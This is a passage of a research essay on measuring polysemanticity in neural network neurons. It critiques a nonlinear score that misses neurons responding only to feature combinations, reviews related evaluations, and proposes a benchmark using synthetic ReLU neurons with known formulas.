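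Bereska and colleagues trained networks with 16 to 128 hidden neurons on several parity tasks at once (deciding whether a group of bits contains an odd number of 1s). Dropout lowered the number of effective features they measured by up to half, and narrow networks lost more than wide ones. The researchers suggest that dropout spreads each feature across more neurons, leaving room for fewer features. If so, a layer can represent fewer features in total while each neuron responds to more of them, so the result neither confirms nor contradicts a fall in the average score per neuron.

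### What the nonlinear score may have missed

Because the nonlinear score approximates on/off responses with all other features absent, neurons that respond only to combinations score 0. Such neurons don't have to be rarely active. Suppose that each feature is present with probability 0.3 and uniformly distributed when present, as in Nonlinear 2 on average. The neuron

ReLU(f1 + f2 + … + f10 − 2)

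is active on about 27% of the examples. No single feature can activate it, so it scores 0, as if it represented nothing. With on/off responses averaged over many backgrounds, it would score 10.

A few neurons that respond only to combinations of features could produce the reported trends. If about half of the 160 hidden neurons in Nonlinear 2 remain after pruning, the mean score would fall by 5% when four neurons with average scores stop responding to single features. The fall could therefore mean that neurons represent fewer features, or that more neurons respond only to combinations. Counting the neurons with a score of 0 would help distinguish these explanations.

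Plettscher could have checked this by scoring the same trained networks with gradients at random feature points, but used only one approximation. Comparing the linear and nonlinear results doesn't help either. Linear 1 and Nonlinear 2 have the same sizes and sparsity, as do Linear 2 and Nonlinear 3, but each experiment has a different feature model, and Plettscher warns against comparing them directly.

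Plettscher knows every feature value, but training decides what the neurons compute, so the correct score for each neuron is unknown. If a second approximation had disagreed with the first, the experiments would not have shown which one was right.

### Other tests with a known answer

Bereska and colleagues came closer to comparing scores. They trained 100 toy networks that each compress 20 features into five neurons, and measured superposition with both the entropy-based count and the sum of the squared weights. Computed from the true weights, both measures correlated at 0.99 with the reference values. The researchers then estimated the features with sparse autoencoders, as if they were unknown. The entropy-based count still correlated at 0.94, but the sum of the squared weights gave values between 0.1 and 0.7 instead of the expected 1 to 4. A measure can therefore work almost perfectly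 with known features and fail with estimated ones. However, the scores describe whole layers, and the five neurons are linear in the features, so the experiment doesn't test the measures on nonlinear neurons.

Example-based scores have had more comparisons:

- *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) showed people images that activate one fairly monosemantic neuron, or a mixture of images from two such neurons. It also compared three measures with people's judgements of polysemanticity, and its own agreed best. A mixture of images resembles the strongest examples of a max neuron, but no neuron produced it, so one can't compute a gradient or an on/off response.
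- *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) announced a benchmark with 1,000 pairs of neurons and people's judgements of which is more monosemantic. This allows different scores to compete on the same neurons, but the reference is human preference, not known features.
- *DUNE* reports four scores for a small language model, Gemma 3 270M. All four put the original neurons last and rank three versions of a sparse autoencoder in the same order. Such agreement between averages is reassuring, but it doesn't show that any of the scores is right about a particular neuron.

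Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, point out that one can check monosemanticity directly only if the relation between concepts and units is known, as in a synthetic setting. For language models, they instead test whether a written explanation predicts when a feature is active. They add that this test can fail when the feature is rarely active. If a feature responds to Socrates and to Los Angeles, but only on 0.01% of tokens, a random sample will probably contain neither.

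Artificial image neurons with OR-like or AND-like behaviour also exist, but researchers have used them to test written descriptions. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a comparison of gradient, on/off, variance and example-based scores on the same neurons with a known answer.

### A test that would compare the scores

Such a test would require few resources. It should start with neurons whose formulas are known, because we can then tell whether a disagreement comes from the score or from our misunderstanding of the neuron.

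1. Draw 32 independent features, each present with probability 0.3 and uniform when present. Repeat the test with features that are always present.
2. Build several hundred neurons as small ReLU networks. They should include linear, max-like and AND-like neurons with one to ten features and unequal weights, and mixtures such as f1 + ReLU(f2 + f3 − 1). Build each max-like neuron in two ways, to reveal scores that depend on how software handles ties.
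3. Compute every score on the same neurons, with the same limit on computation.
4. Round each score to a whole number k and select the k features with the largest values under that method.
5. Hold the selected features fixed, redraw all the others, and measure how much the activation changes. Half the mean squared change, divided by the activation's variance, is the share of the variance that the selection fails to explain.

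A score succeeds if its selection leaves at most 5% unexplained and no smaller selection meets that limit. Without the second condition, a method could succeed by selecting all 32 features every time.

Example-based methods produce groups of examples instead of a value for each feature, so they need adapting. For instance, Gupta and Kumar's clustering step could use the feature values in place of image vectors. One could then compare the number of clusters with the number of features needed. But the AND neuron's single cluster would count as a failure only if we don't accept the conjunction as a feature.

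For a few neurons, we can calculate the results in advance. The table assumes sparse features and ignores ties.

| Neuron | Plettscher's score | From mean absolute derivatives | From averaged on/off responses | Features needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 + f2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| max(f1, f2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| ReLU(f1 + f2 − 1) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| f1 + ReLU(f2 + f3 − 1) | 1 | 1.09 | 1.3 | 3 |
| ReLU(f1 + … + f10 − 2) | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

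All three methods fail on the mixed neuron. Fixing f1 leaves 8.6% of the neuron's variance unexplained, and fixing both f1 and f2 still leaves 7.3%. With a tolerance of 10% instead of 5%, f1 alone would be enough and all three methods would succeed. No tolerance is obviously correct, so reports of the test should include results for several.

The score from the square roots of the mixed neuron's total Sobol' indices is 1.56, which rounds to 2 and fails at both tolerances, even though the criterion, like the indices, is based on variance. The test is still worth repeating with the largest change in activation instead of the mean squared change, since a rare but large response may matter more to someone who wants to control the network.

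The next stage would use trained networks, because the differences matter only if training produces neurons like these. The intervention doesn't require a formula for the neuron, so it also works in Plettscher's set-up. Linear and ReLU versions of the observed model should learn from the same examples, with at least ten random seeds each. Some unpruned networks should get the same extra training as the pruned ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* recommends randomising the model as a control when testing how well a method recovers known features. Here, this control would show how much of a score comes from the encoder and the architecture rather than from what the network learned.

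The survey also describes models trained on board games as a possible step towards more realistic networks. Researchers have a partial list of relevant properties for these models, such as the state of the board, but they would have to establish which properties a model represents before using the list to evaluate a method. The missing properties are a problem for polysemanticity scores, because a neuron that responds to one listed feature and three unlisted ones would look monosemantic.

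If scores from the empty background and from many backgrounds agree for nearly all trained neurons, Plettscher's version is accurate enough, and it would take very little computation if responses were exactly on/off. If the scores often disagree, the nonlinear pruning experiments need a new analysis, since their falling averages may come from neurons scored as representing nothing.
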